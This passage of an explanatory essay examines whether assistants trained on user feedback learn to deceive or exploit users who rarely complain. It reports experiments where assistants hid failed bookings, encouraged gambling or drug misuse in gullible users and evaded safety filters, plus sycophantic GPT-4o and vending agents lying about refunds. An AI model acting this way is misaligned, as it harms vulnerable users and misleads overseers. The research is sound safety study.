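Skill also doesn't help evaluators notice faults they aren't looking for. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less relevant.

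### Automated judges and real customers

Automated judges are convenient to study because researchers can show them hundreds of known errors and count how many they accept. But a judge grades every answer, usually with the correct answer or a rubric to check against. A customer often has neither, and may not bother to complain even if she notices the error. A judge's error rate therefore corresponds only to the part of complaint propensity that depends on noticing errors.

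Judges and people also miss different failures. Some judges accept an answer that doesn't attempt to solve the customer's problem, which the customer would immediately see is useless. But she might believe a fluent, false account of her warranty that a judge with access to the warranty would reject. A judge's weaknesses are therefore a poor guide to what customers will overlook.

A company could measure what people overlook by showing paid volunteers answers with known errors. Volunteers looking for errors would probably catch more of them than customers who only want an answer, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators presumably did too. But a customer knows what she ordered and has money at stake, so she may catch some errors that a volunteer would miss.

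The judges in these studies also stayed the same throughout training, whereas people learn. A customer who finds the supposedly cancelled subscription on her next bill may distrust later confirmations and warn her friends. That helps other customers, but it corrects the assistant only if she also complains to the company and the company links her complaint to the earlier conversation.

### Annotators and users

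Paid annotators also differ in skill, but a policy usually can't exploit this by tailoring its answers to each annotator. Suppose 70% of a company's annotators notice 80% of misleading warranty answers and the rest notice only 10%. If the policy's input doesn't indicate who will check an answer, every misleading answer has the same 59% chance of being noticed. The skilled annotators therefore help discourage misleading answers even in conversations that less skilled ones check.

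When a company trains on users' own reactions, the person who reacts also wrote the messages, so the messages can hint at what that person would notice. A customer who quotes a clause of the warranty has evidently read it, while one who asks what a warranty is probably hasn't. The first would notice a misleading answer 80% of the time and the second only 10% of the time, so the policy could learn to answer the first honestly and mislead the second. Trust can also be a cue. After the failed cancellation, the policy might admit the failure to a customer who asks for a reference number but send a false confirmation to one who has thanked it for every previous answer.

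A reward model trained on users' reactions can also pick up such cues, but one trained on the pooled judgments of anonymous annotators learns roughly what the average annotator would think of a reply.

Anonymity does not protect against errors that most annotators miss. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were anonymous to the model, but most of them made more mistakes after it was trained. A model can also sometimes tell annotators apart. If a company sends medical conversations to doctors and everything else to general staff, the model can infer from the topic how skilled the evaluator is likely to be. Annotators who write their own test questions also reveal what they know, just as customers do.

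## Experiments that train models on simulated users' feedback

Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users to test whether the models would learn to treat different kinds of user differently. In their main experiment on targeting, a few gameable users rewarded harmful replies and the rest punished them. None of the simulated users kept quiet about a harm, so the results are better evidence about gameable users than about silent ones.

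### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four settings and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write about 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Setting | What the user brings | Opening situations | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A continuing problem, such as gambling, drinking or anger | 76,800 | Encourage the harmful habit |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which always fails | 12,800 | Hide the failure |
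| Advice | Doubts about doing something risky for the first time | 25,600 | Play down the risk |
| Politics | A question that hints at the user's own opinion | 12,800 | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The assistant in most experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The user was also a language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the advice setting and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the other three, where the same model therefore wrote and rated the replies.

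Training went in rounds. From a typical batch of 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten with the highest ratings as having received a thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as having received a thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They did this because the models simulating the users were very bad at following instructions to react only rarely, which would have been a more natural way to get occasional clicks.

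The researchers then adjusted the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only single replies marked good or bad. Companies receive thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in this form. Many other methods need two replies to the same message and a judgment about which is better.

For each marked reply, KTO computes *r*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model now gives the reply and the probability that an unchanged copy of the model gives it. KTO also uses *z*, the model's average drift away from the copy. Training tries to raise a total to which each good reply adds σ(β(*r* − *z*)) and each bad one adds σ(β(*z* − *r*)), apart from weights that balance the two kinds of reply. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how soon the curve flattens. Training therefore makes good replies more likely and bad ones less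 likely, but it gains little by changing any single reply's probability very far. The updated assistant then talks to new users, and the cycle starts again.

### What the assistants learned

Williams and colleagues first made every user gameable. The assistant behaved well almost all the time at the start, except in some conversations in the advice setting. It could find harmful replies only by producing them at random, which its safety training made less likely, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

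In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential drug probably wouldn't make much difference.

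The booking setting is the closest to a shop's support assistant. The assistant tries to make the booking and gets an error message that the user can't see. After training, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it hadn't tried, for example by asking for more details, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same experiments, Carroll (2024) points out that every user is gameable in this setting because nobody can check the assistant's claim at the time.

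The design made these results likely. The simulated customer was told that the user doesn't like errors, so an honest admission got a poor rating. The assistant was told that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, although it was also told not to invent ticket details. In the advice setting, users who went ahead with the risky action always enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. In the published version, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it would be.

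The results held for more than one model and training method. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Training models only to imitate the best-rated conversations had similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Conversations of up to ten turns did not produce noticeably more harm than short ones, but training on them was unstable, so a better method might give a different result.

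### When only 2% of users are gameable

For the targeting experiment, Williams and colleagues returned to the therapy setting and mixed two kinds of user. When the problem was overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot couldn't see these wishes, but it could see notes about the users, presented as its memory of them. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

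The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to treat the others properly. This selective harm showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell, even at 2%. In one demonstration, the researchers gave the assistant trained with 2% gameable users two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions had the same history and message and differed only in character traits. The assistant offered the independent version help with the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version to shout more often.

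Two per cent of a 160-conversation batch is about three conversations. If all three had ratings extreme enough to count as clicks, they would make up 15% of the 20 conversations used for training. Selecting the strongest reactions can therefore give a small group of enthusiastic users a lot of influence.

The word "gullible" is an unusually strong clue, so the researchers also tried weaker ones. Half of the users were gameable in all of these tests.

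| What distinguished gameable users | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| A note that they liked red, when others liked blue | Targeting, faster than with the word "gullible" |
| No note, but a fairly clear difference in the first message | Targeting, also faster |
| No note, and only a subtle difference in the first message | Little targeting with one reply per conversation, but clear targeting with two |
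| Nothing at the start, so only the user's next message could help | Harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |

The colour test matters most for the wider question. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to persuade, so the assistant must have learned the connection from the feedback rather than from an existing idea of what gullible people are like. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed training by making the assistant more careful at first.

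The last test shows how much the 2% result depends on a clear clue to which users are gameable. When gameable and other users started out identical, harmful behaviour was 3.75 times as common with gameable users. If those rates held with 2% gameable users, about 93% of the harmful conversations would involve users who punish harm, so training would probably suppress the behaviour. The researchers expected the rates to change with the gameable share, but they didn't run this test at 2%. In the published version, they also say that targeting depends partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

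The measure of harm may have slightly exaggerated the gap. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and for milder problems such as overeating, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it was shown a description of the user as gullible. In the main experiment, that description appeared only for gameable users. The colour test doesn't have this problem, and the advice to the restaurant owner clearly differs between the two versions.

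The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the model's notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but the model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. The model occasionally wrote openly about exploiting someone's weakness, but a company searching only for such admissions would have missed most of the harm.

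### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training by mixing examples from public collections of safe and unsafe replies into every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm. One likely reason is that they did not involve the users whom the assistant was learning to exploit, so it could learn to reply safely in the examples and still exploit those users.

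They then had GPT-4o-mini read conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. In one version of this filter, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful, and in another it was also given a long list of principles. A third version scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. The fourth used vetoed replies as examples of bad behaviour instead of discarding them. Filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every setting, and the benefits of the scoring version and the bad examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

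In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but taught it to steer people away from booking. When a customer wanted a film festival pass and the system failed, the filtered assistant remarked that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. A customer who gets a false confirmation will find out on arriving without a ticket, but one who decides not to go may never learn that anything went wrong. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place and another behaviour replaces it.

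The judge missed this kind of steering even though it had been told that users couldn't see the error and that hiding errors was an example of deception. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

This second failure is more surprising. Suppose the filter allows replies with harm scores up to 2, and gameable users prefer a reply that scores 1.9 to one that scores 1.1. Training pushes the assistant towards the more indulgent reply, and nothing stops that push at 2. Once the assistant goes past the limit, the filter discards its replies, but discarding a reply doesn't make it less likely next time. This probably explains part of the failure, but not why using vetoed replies as bad examples also didn't fully solve the problem.

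After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave out their feedback. Carroll had no tested answer, but said the trained model already seemed able to detect which traits made a user vulnerable. Leaving out these users' feedback would remove the reward for exploiting them. It would also discard their complaints, so training would get no more signal from them than from silent users.

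### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers then ran three public safety tests on the trained models. One asks quiz questions and measures how far the answers shift when the user suggests an answer. Another asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and measures whether the comments change with the user's opinion of it. The third has the model finish sentences 25 times each and counts how many sentences produce at least one toxic ending. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where lower is better:

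| Model | Quiz answers | Comments on work | Toxic endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that harmed only gameable users scored slightly better on the tests than it had before training. None of the tests includes a gullible person who wants approval for a harmful plan, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour. Safety data improved the scores further but left most of the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations unchanged. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

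A company that tests on realistic conversations can still miss harm to a small group of users if it looks only at the average. If 2% of users are gameable, and a model harms all of them and nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2%. To find the harm, the company would have to compare groups of users, which requires some idea of which groups to compare.

The harmful behaviour did carry over to new situations that resembled the training, spreading easily to kinds of problem the researchers had held out and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings. So the tests missed the harm because they covered the wrong things, not because the models had memorised a few conversations.

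### A follow-up with eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused the therapy, advice and political settings with a different training method and eleven models from four families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. The original advice and political settings had only gameable users, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some messages. It made some users in the advice setting sound more eager for approval, and it made some users in the political setting sound more fixed in their views and others less fixed.

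Their training method, GRPO, generates several replies to the same message (five in this study) and reinforces those that score higher than the others. They trained each model three times in each setting. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful the replies were, and they recorded the largest gap in harmfulness between replies to gameable users and replies to other users at any point in training.

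Some models learned to target gameable users, which confirms the basic finding with a different method. But targeting didn't consistently increase or decrease with model size. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its largest gap, where 1 would mean that larger models always targeted these users more and −1 that they always targeted them less.

| Setting | Correlation with size |
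|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

The political result is the least secure, because it weakens considerably when certain single models are left out.

The contrast between therapy and advice is odd, since both involve someone tempted to do something harmful. To investigate it, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like therapy, one step at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and targeting. Adding notes that described vulnerable users had only a small, inconsistent effect. When the researchers also removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in therapy, where larger models did less harm.

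They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting when users write as if they want approval. An ordinary support assistant is more like the advice setting, because it has no therapist's role and the way customers write reveals how easily they can be persuaded.

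Safety training clearly helped in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no targeting. Eshuijs and colleagues think GRPO preserves this protection better than the original method, KTO. KTO picked the most extreme conversations from a batch of 160, so a rare harmful reply could be among the few used for training. GRPO compares five replies to one message, so it has few harmful replies to reinforce if the model almost never writes one. This explanation is reasonable, but they trained every model with GRPO, so they couldn't confirm it by comparing the methods.

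The protection can also fail late in training. In the therapy setting, one model with 4 billion parameters showed no targeting in the first half of training, but its gap then rose sharply and ended larger than in either of the two smaller models in its family. Models that all began with no gap ended with very different gaps, and samples taken before training gave little indication of which models would become harmful.

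Existing safety tests were mostly poor predictors too. The best was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion. Models that did well on it before training developed smaller gaps in the advice setting (a correlation of −0.87), but in therapy the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. Williams and colleagues had found that tests could miss targeting after it had developed. The follow-up suggests that most tests also don't predict which models are at risk.

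### How realistic the evidence is

Simulated users let researchers study harmful advice without giving it to real people, but their reactions are only as realistic as the models that generate them. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate replies that Llama-3.1-8B had rated while simulating the users. The two models' ratings were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale only 12% of the time. Their rankings of the replies agreed better, with a rank correlation of 0.57. A simulated user's ratings therefore depend a good deal on which model is used, and training can exploit that model's particular preferences.

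The measurements of harm are more reliable. Three of the study's authors scored 150 replies without knowing which model had written them, and the automated judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. The judge tended to rate therapy and advice replies as less harmful than the humans did, so the study probably doesn't exaggerate the harm in those settings.

The assistant could also earn high ratings from gameable users without being harmful. In the therapy setting, the harm score explained only about 5% of the variation in these users' ratings. Replies were rated higher if they asked questions and lower if they were full of cautions. Several of the larger models earned high ratings in this safer way. A company might therefore reduce harm by making honest replies more pleasant, though this wouldn't help if the honest reply is that a booking has failed.

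All of these assistants are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and extrapolating from 14 billion parameters to today's leading models is unreliable. Newer models have had more safety training, which should make harmful replies rarer at the start, but they are also better at picking up hints about a user. The follow-up found evidence of both effects, and which was stronger depended on the setting.

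Real people may be harder to game than simulated users instructed to want approval, but the argument depends only on a small minority behaving like those simulated users. A few people with a gambling problem would plausibly give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that approved of their next bet. Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators also showed that training a model can lead real people to accept more wrong answers, though it did not test whether a model treats different people differently.

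### Why gameable users can't stand in for silent ones

Both sets of experiments reward the assistant directly for harming gameable users. A silent user doesn't reward harm but is unlikely to punish it, so the assistant gains from harming her only if the harm raises another part of its score enough to outweigh the risk of a complaint.

In the shop example, suppose as before that silence counts as a success, and that half of the ordinary customers and 5% of the silent ones complain about the misleading answer. A gameable customer gives a thumbs-up to the misleading answer and a thumbs-down to the truth. The table shows how much the average score changes when the assistant misleads a customer instead of telling her the truth, first when the truth costs the shop nothing and then when it leads to a refund, which deducts 0.2 from the score.

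| Customer | No deduction for a refund | Deduction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Silent | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Gameable | +1.00 | +1.20 |

Williams and colleagues tested something like the first column, with ordinary and gameable users. Their scores came entirely from users' ratings, and no penalty like a refund lowered the score for honesty, so they would have had no reason to expect the model to target a silent user. The comparison is weaker still because their method kept only the conversations with the strongest reactions. Gameable users had an outsized influence on training, but a silent user's conversations would have been among the 140 discarded from each batch.

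The experiments still support two parts of the argument about silent users. A policy can learn to harm users selectively based on an arbitrary cue, such as a favourite colour, and it can do this even if it starts out well-behaved and the group is small. Both results depend on how training works, not on why the harm is rewarded. But in the table, the reward for misleading a silent customer is only 0.15, compared with 1.20 for a gameable one. With a weaker incentive, the policy may take longer to learn the behaviour, or safety training may be enough to suppress it.

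The booking setting is closer to the case of users who don't complain, because the customer can't detect the assistant's lie. When the assistant ignores the failure and asks for more details, it avoids a bad rating without necessarily earning a very good one. But every booking customer was equally unable to see the error, so the assistant had no particular customers to target.

### An experiment on silence itself

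A direct test would need customers who want the same thing and differ only in how readily they complain. Suppose each simulated customer asks about a double charge and would be equally harmed by a misleading answer. A program, rather than a language model, could check whether the assistant told the truth and then decide at random whether the customer complains. When misled, nine in ten customers would have a 50% chance of complaining, and the rest would have a 5% chance. Using a program would avoid the trouble Williams and colleagues had getting language models to react only rarely.

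The assistant's notes could mention a favourite colour, which for silent customers would be red in half of the training runs and blue in the other half. If the assistant treated people who like red worse for some unrelated reason, swapping the colours would reveal it. The assistant should start out misleading both groups at the same known rate, say 20%.

The researchers would then compare runs with and without the refund deduction. Without it, misleading answers to ordinary customers should become rare, while those to silent customers should fall more slowly, which would indicate neglect. With it, if targeting occurs, the rate for silent customers should rise above 20% while the rate for everyone else falls. Further runs would provide the comparison with equally vocal users by having every misled customer complain 45.5% of the time, the same average as before.

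Repeating all this with silence counted as a success, as a failure and left out would require 24 combinations, or 120 runs with five repeats of each. Eshuijs and colleagues report that their runs took between 15 and 40 minutes on average, so 120 similar runs would take at most about 80 hours. Each of their runs used 600 messages with five replies to each, so if one customer in ten were silent, 300 replies would go to silent customers. If 20% of those replies were misleading, they would draw about three complaints, so the experiment might need longer runs to distinguish real learning from chance.

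A second version could replace the colours with apologetic and curt wording, and could separate customers who don't notice the error from those who notice but don't complain. The difference between these two groups might matter once the assistant can choose its words, because a more convincing explanation can stop people from noticing an error but is less likely to affect someone who has noticed it and never complains.

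## What products and markets show

There appears to be no public case of a deployed AI system that has learned to target people who don't complain. An outsider would struggle to find one, because finding one would require records of how the system treated different groups of users before and after training. But real products have shown that users' ratings can reward harmful replies. Ordinary markets also provide some evidence about how sellers treat customers who are likely to complain.

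### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began to withdraw the update the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, and the weight on each one shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

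The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes could together reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The candid reply still scores 0.06 points higher with any two of the changes, but the flattering reply scores 0.06 points higher with all three. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

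Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. But the clicks were also part of the reward, so a model that had learned to earn clicks by flattering people would do well on this test. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have supported their impression, and it relied on the users' reactions instead.

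After the release, OpenAI needed two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, to conclude that something was wrong. So users' reactions contributed to the problem and then helped to expose it. OpenAI doesn't explain why test users liked what people later disliked in general use. Perhaps flattery is pleasant at first and tiresome after a few days, or perhaps the people who objected were never the ones clicking thumbs-up.

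The episode shows that a reward based on clicks can favour replies that are bad for the people clicking, and not only when the users are simulated. It isn't evidence of neglect or targeting, because the update went to everyone and OpenAI doesn't report whether it affected some users more than others. OpenAI did find that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, which hints at a more selective effect, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

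Flattery is also unusually easy to notice, since users can tell from the reply alone that a chatbot has praised a silly idea. The quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that complaints would expose harms users can't see for themselves, such as a false answer about a warranty.

### Vulnerable people in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. Severe forms include Claude confirming a user's belief that the authorities are watching her, and writing message after message for a user to send to a partner.

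Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

The model also rated each user's vulnerability:

| Level | What the conversation shows |
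|---|---|
| None | A stable user with good judgment and adequate support |
| Mild | Some stress, but the user is coping and still has support |
| Moderate | Acute distress, a major disruption in the user's life or impaired decision-making |
| Severe | A crisis or an immediate danger, with severely impaired capacity |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which would be roughly 300,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The count depends on what people disclose, so it probably misses some of those who are slowest to say that anything is wrong. For example, someone who asks Claude for help with a letter and never mentions that she is about to lose her home would count as stable.

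Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Among those conversations, signs that the harm had happened were also more common when the user was more vulnerable. These patterns don't show that Claude treats vulnerable people worse than others who make the same request. Disempowerment potential was much more common in conversations about relationships (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%), and people in a crisis have more reason to talk about relationships and health. The same model also rated vulnerability and risk from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could easily have scored high on both.

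### How users rated risky conversations

For a separate analysis, Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This pattern held for false beliefs, judgments and actions, and was consistent across topics.

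Users gave substantially below-average ratings when there were signs that they had judged or acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, and most of them went on believing it.

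This fits the distinction between noticing a harm and speaking up about it. Users gave bad ratings when they had noticed the harm and good ratings when they hadn't. A company that trained on these ratings would penalise the harms that users recognised and reward some of those they missed.

Even people who notice a problem may never report it. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who acts on Claude's advice and later regrets it may not return to the conversation to object. They found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They treat both figures as probable lower bounds. If only one in ten people who took such an action came back to mention it, the true rate would be 0.18%.

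The ratings also can't show that people preferred a harmful reply to a better one. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some users may have been grateful for 50 good replies and overlooked a bad one.

### A reward that doesn't mind

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a more carefully built reward has the same weakness. They used a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between replies. Its Anthropic-style training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these samples.

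The share of disempowering replies among the preference model's picks changed little as the sets grew. It would have risen if the model had favoured such replies. On these prompts, then, training with this reward would do little to make an assistant more or less likely to disempower people.

That is the only sign of neglect in the study, and it is a mild one. If a harm falls mostly on vulnerable people and the reward doesn't depend on it, training won't remove it. The evidence is limited, since the prompts were unrealistic by design and the model that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. The study offers no evidence of targeting, because it doesn't compare Claude's treatment of vulnerable users before and after training. It also doesn't measure whether those users rate conversations less often than others.

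### When the mix of ratings changes

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the rise took several months, and users may also have become more willing to talk about personal problems.

Another of their explanations is that as models get better at ordinary tasks, users have fewer ordinary failures to report, so other conversations make up more of the feedback. If a company gets 900 ratings a day on technical work and 100 on personal problems, and the technical ratings fall by half because the assistant makes fewer mistakes, the share of ratings about personal problems rises from 10% to 18%, even though nobody has changed how they rate anything. Gameable users could gain influence over training in the same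 way, without the company deciding to give it to them.

A test on live users would probably not reveal a harm limited to the most vulnerable users. Suppose a company tries a new version in 100,000 conversations and users rate one in a hundred. About 333 of those conversations would involve severe vulnerability, and about three of the 1,000 ratings would come from them. If the new version turned those three from thumbs-down to thumbs-up by telling people what they wanted to hear, overall approval would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone could easily move approval by a full point, and even if the company noticed the rise, it would look like an improvement.

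### Complainers who protect everyone else

Legal scholars have long debated whether a few alert customers can protect the rest. The older theory is that if some customers read the small print and a seller can't tell which ones, the seller has to offer everyone fair terms. But in many markets almost nobody reads the small print.

Arbel and Shapira (2020), in *Theory of the Nudnik*, argue that a different minority of customers, the nudniks, benefits the rest. A nudnik (Yiddish, roughly, for a nag) will spend hours fighting a four-dollar overcharge because the fight itself satisfies her. She complains to managers and regulators, posts reviews and sometimes sues. Some of her complaints are petty, but Arbel and Shapira argue that most nudniks act in good faith. One nudnik may be enough to discipline a seller, since a single review can reach many people.

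Suppose a shop could overcharge each of its 1,000 customers by $4, but ten of them are nudniks who would each cost it $500 in lost sales if overcharged. Overcharging everyone would bring in $4,000 and lose $5,000, so the shop charges everyone correctly. If it could recognise the nudniks, it would charge them correctly and overcharge the other 990, gaining $3,960.

The shop can profit from overcharging even if it recognises few of the nudniks. If it spots three of the ten and also spares 100 ordinary customers by mistake, it makes $3,588 from the remaining 897 people and loses $3,500 to the seven nudniks it missed, so it ends up $88 ahead. A policy that looks for silent users needs a very accurate cue when they are rare, but here the complainers are rare, so the shop can assume that anyone who doesn't look like a nudnik will keep quiet. Nudniks protect other customers better when they do more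 damage. If each one cost the shop $2,000, it would have to recognise nine of the ten to profit from overcharging.

Arbel and Shapira think sellers are getting better at predicting complaints and limiting their effect. Companies can record who has complained before, predict who will complain next and estimate how many people a complaint would reach, for instance from the customer's social media following. They can then placate likely complainers with special treatment, bury bad reviews under good ones or refuse to deal with people who write bad reviews, as some Airbnb hosts reportedly do.

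Arbel and Shapira want the law to let customers share what they know without interference from sellers, make regulators investigate complaints faster and make it easier for customers to sue. These measures would help nudniks who have a grievance. They would do less about a seller that identifies nudniks in advance and treats them well, because those customers would have nothing to complain about and might never learn that the seller had overcharged everyone else.

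An assistant trained on complaints could learn to divide customers the same way, even if nobody built a score for it. If it learned to correct mistakes only for people who write like complainers, they would stop complaining and the shop would lose its main source of information about the mistakes.

### Who pays for the placated customers

Arbel and Shapira focus on the benefit to consumers as a whole. In *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism*, Furth-Matzkin replies that the losses would fall mainly on poorer and less educated customers, because people who complain tend to be richer and better educated. Her evidence comes largely from surveys and complaint records, most of which link complaining to both income and education.

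She has two further objections, which apply even when sellers can't predict who will complain. One is that richer and better-educated customers are more likely to look for online reviews and use them well, so they benefit more from other people's complaints. The other is that a company may change its products to suit complainers whose wishes are unusual, and then raise prices for everyone, including customers who never wanted the change. This would be neglect, as when a reward model learns only from the users who react.

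The argument about predicted complainers comes closer to describing targeting, but there is little field evidence for it. Furth-Matzkin gives no figures on who gets refunds or who can return goods late. Her most direct evidence comes from her interviews with people who had worked in shops around Chicago. A former clerk at an expensive rug shop told her that the official delivery fee was $100, but that he sometimes waived it for customers who asked. He remembered those customers as typically white baby boomers, and said that Black customers usually didn't ask.

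This is one man's memory of one shop, and he wasn't predicting who would complain. He responded to people who spoke up and charged the others the normal price, so at most it is a case of neglect. Whether anyone was harmed also depends on what the customers were owed. A customer who pays the advertised delivery fee gets what she agreed to, even if someone else got a better deal, but one who pays twice for the same rug and never gets the extra payment back has lost money that belongs to her.

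Sellers have other reasons to favour the rich. Furth-Matzkin describes companies that estimate a caller's wealth to decide whether she reaches a special service line or an unhelpful call centre. A wealthy customer might get a refund because she spends a lot, whether or not she would have complained. To show that some customers are treated worse because they rarely complain, a study would have to compare customers who are equally valuable to the company but differ in how readily they complain.

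She expects sellers to treat poorer complainers differently too. A company is unlikely to turn away a rich customer who complains, but it might stop serving a poorer one who rarely buys anything and whose objections would do little damage. Complaining could leave such a customer worse off than keeping quiet, and a system that learned from the company's past decisions would have few complaints from people like that in its data.

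Markets are a plausible example of deliberate targeting, because companies can score customers on how likely they are to complain and have a financial reason to use the scores. But people decide to build and use those scores, so the practice isn't evidence that an AI system would discover targeting during training. The claim that targeting leaves quiet customers worse off is also mostly inferred from who complains.

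### AI agents that skip refunds

More direct evidence about refunds comes from tests run by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Unhappy customers can write at any time to ask for a refund. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then chose not to pay it. According to Inc., which quotes Andon Labs' account, the model considered the risk of bad reviews but decided that processing the refund would take too much time. It later refused many other refunds. In a review of its year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among the strategies that had worked and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

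Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, among later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 did not. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty rather than because the plan was wrong. If so, its honesty could depend on whether anyone was likely to object.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs in which models competed with one another. The winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave customers back $655. Opus 5 decided in one run to leave refund emails unanswered, because it saw no clear penalty for doing so and would save both money and computing effort.

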